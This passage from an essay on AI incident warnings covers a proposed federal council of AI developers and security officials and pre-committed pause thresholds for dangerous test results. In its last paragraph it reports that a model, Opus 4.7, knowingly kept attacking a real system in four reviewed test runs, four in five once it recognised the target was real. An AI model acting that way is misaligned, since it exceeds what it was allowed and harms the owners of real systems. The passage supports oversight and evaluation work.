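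The events of summer 2026 provide some support for each side. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find break-ins that nobody had noticed, so one company's warning produced a useful response at another. But the developers chose most of the remedies themselves and will largely decide when those remedies are enough.

In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposes a federal council of AI developers and security officials that would meet weekly. It would combine weak signals from different companies and report to one White House official with the authority to order tests or an emergency response. The council would address a problem seen at OpenAI, where early signs never reached the people who could have interpreted them.

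The council would begin by asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals. That question guards against failures of imagination but also encourages people to fit every sign to the worst explanation. The article's examples, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Fukushima meltdown, are all cases in which the worst happened. The council would weigh evidence for and against each scenario, and that evidence would need to include how often the same signs appear when nothing is wrong.

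Someone convinced that catastrophe is likely may exaggerate an ambiguous incident to provoke action, which makes later warnings less credible. Developers and governments could reduce both exaggeration and excuses for inaction by deciding in advance how they would respond to particular results.

Such a commitment has to specify which test runs to count. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model knowingly continues to attack a real system in more than 1 in 10,000 test runs. Opus 4.7 did so in four of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 35,000, so the developer would not have to pause. If the promise covered only runs in which the model had recognised that its target was real, the rate would be four in five, and the developer would have to pause.
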